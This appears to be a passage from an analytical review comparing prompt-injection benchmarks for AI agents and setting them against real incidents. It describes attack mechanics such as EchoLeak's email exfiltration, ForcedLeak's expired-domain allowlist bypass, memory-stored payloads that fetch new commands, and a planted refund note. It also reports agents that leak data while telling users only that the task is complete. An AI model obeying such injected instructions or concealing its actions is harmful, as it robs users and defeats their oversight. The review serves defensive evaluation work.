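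These benchmarks differ in their tasks, attacks and scoring. MetaPI allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same method to create attacks for all three of its tests. Six defences have results on all three with the same DeepSeek model. Ranking them by net attack success gives a Kendall's τ of 0.64 between AppWorld and VitaBench, 0.41 between VitaBench and Terminal-Bench, and 0.28 between AppWorld and Terminal-Bench. Marking untrusted text was the second-best of the six defences on VitaBench, where it cut attack success from 46% to 20%, but the worst on Terminal-Bench, where attack success fell only from 44% to 38%.

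Each result comes from a single run of 45 to 85 attacks, so chance could account for some of the reordering. But chance does not explain why PromptArmor's rate rose from below 1% on AgentDojo to between 35% and 44% on all three tests. Less familiar environments and payloads developed over several rounds are both plausible reasons, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

### Do benchmarks agree about models?

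Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks, and the benchmarks' rankings seemed unrelated. AgentDojo and *INJECAGENT* might be expected to agree because both test prompt injection, but the comparison can't show whether they rank ten of the models similarly, since those ten all had no successful attacks in 50 *INJECAGENT* cases. The researchers had already chosen *INJECAGENT*'s stronger attacks because the basic ones produced rates near zero for most models.

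The overall conclusion also depends heavily on whether the AgentDojo scores were reversed. For the 11 models with complete results, Kendall's W recalculated from the published rates, with a correction for ties, is 0.19, not far from the reported 0.10. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises it to 0.56.

Much of that increase comes from Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe model on all four benchmarks if the scores were reversed. That one scoring error could turn near-total disagreement into moderate agreement, though the calculation doesn't show that the error occurred. Until somebody checks the individual runs, the study is weak evidence either way.

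### No check against real incidents

Li and colleagues also surveyed 40 benchmarks of agent safety and found that none had been validated against incidents in deployed systems. End-to-end scores therefore have no comparison with real compromise, whereas component scores can be compared with at least some end-to-end results.

Most of the benchmarks also differ somewhat from deployed systems. Li and colleagues class 34 of the 40 as sandboxed, meaning that agents use simulated or isolated tools. They class only WASP as live, but it runs on private copies of websites and doesn't attack a public service.

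One argument is that agents behave unsafely more often in more realistic benchmarks. The main evidence offered is that unsafe rates were 50–86% in a benchmark with working tools, but 23.9% in one where a language model imitates the tools. The two benchmarks have different tasks, and the 23.9% is for the safest agent tested, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to realism.

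A benchmark's definition of an attack can also differ from a company's definition of a loss. When a task relies on a document, MetaPI counts a payload in that document as an attack only if it gets the agent to do something beyond the document owner's authority. A supplier decides how much to charge, so a false amount on its own invoice doesn't count, but an unrelated email that persuades the agent to pay the same false amount does. This rule sensibly separates prompt injection from ordinary false information, but the furniture maker would lose the same amount of money in both cases.

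### What the incident record adds

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and divides an attack into seven possible stages. The payload enters the model's context and overcomes the model's restrictions. It may then explore what the system can do, persist beyond one session, fetch new commands from the attacker and spread to other systems or users. The last stage is the harm itself. By the paper's count, 22 of the 36 attacks went through at least four stages, but none of the three from 2023 did.

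*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that most injection benchmarks use single-stage attacks. These look much simpler than the attacks in the record, but Brodt and colleagues define a stage differently. They count entry, overcoming restrictions and harm separately, so even a simple attack usually has three stages. They also count a payload as persistent if it sits in an email or document that the system might retrieve again. By these definitions, many AgentDojo attacks would also have three or four stages.

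EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the four-stage cases. The attacker's instructions arrived in an email, Copilot's retrieval system later mixed that email with other content, and private data left the company without the user clicking on anything. The attack could succeed only because the system accepted the email as material for an answer, the model followed the instructions, and nothing stopped the data from going out. A test that placed the email directly in the model's context would have covered only whether the model followed the instructions.

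Other cases involve events that a typical benchmark leaves out. Some payloads tell the assistant to act only after the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks". In a 2024 demonstration, instructions stored in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly check a web page for new commands. Its later behaviour depended on what the attacker wrote there, so no test of the original payload could have covered it.

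The ForcedLeak attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent for customer records, got past a fixed rule that allowed data to go only to approved web domains. One of those domains had expired, and an attacker could buy it for $5. A component test would have correctly found that the rule blocked every unapproved domain. The furniture maker's register of approved suppliers would have the same weakness if a supplier went out of business and someone else bought its domain.

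This record can show which kinds of attack are possible, but not how often they succeed. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, and there is no matching count of failed attempts. The increase in stages over time could reflect more capable attackers, agents with more tools, or researchers looking for more elaborate attacks.

### Attacks built around a whole task

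Liu, Han and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5 against attacks that unfold over several steps of a longer task. In one case, the agent was reconciling a shop's orders and had two legitimate refunds to make. The response to the first refund included a false note that an earlier refund to another customer had never arrived. The agent checked the order, amount and recipient against genuine records, found that they matched, and sent that customer another $3,612.59.

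No part of the note had to look like a command. The agent's checks made the attack more convincing because the false claim was about the one fact the agent couldn't confirm or refute from the records.

For each attack, the researchers gave a language model the complete record of a clean run, and the model planned a payload around it. They then reran the task without changing the payload during the run. According to a language-model judge, 505 of 834 attempts succeeded against Claude Code (61%) and 765 of 1,236 against Codex (62%). In AgentDojo tests with fixed templates, attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 1% of the time.

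The 62% isn't an estimate of how often attackers will succeed in practice. Liu and colleagues caution against using their collection to estimate that, because their search favoured certain combinations of goal and entry point. Few outsiders would also have a full record of how the agent does the same task. The judge made some mistakes too. In a final review of 256 selected attacks on each agent, people rejected 14 of the supposed successes against Claude Code and 15 against Codex. But these errors are much too small to explain the gap between 1% and 62%, and the 1% would have been a bad forecast for any attacker who knew the task well.

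### Whether the user notices

The extra refund appeared in the agent's final report, where a careful reader might have caught it. Other attacks left less for the user to notice. In Shaw's test, the only attack that succeeded against the undefended GPT-5.6 Terra agent sent data to the attacker, while the agent told the user only that the requested task was complete. In one of the Terminal-Bench attacks by Wang and colleagues, the agent copied a file of system accounts and then fixed the user's program correctly, so the program passed all its tests.

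These single cases can't show how often attacks stay hidden. Benchmarks usually record whether the attacker achieved their goal and whether the agent completed the user's task, but not whether the user could have noticed the attack. Two agents with the same attack success rate can therefore expose a company to different losses. If the furniture maker's agent mentions in its summary that it sent bank details to a "verification" address, the clerk can call the bank that afternoon. If it doesn't, the company may learn of the attack only when money goes missing, and the attack in the price list may have succeeded on other requests in the meantime.
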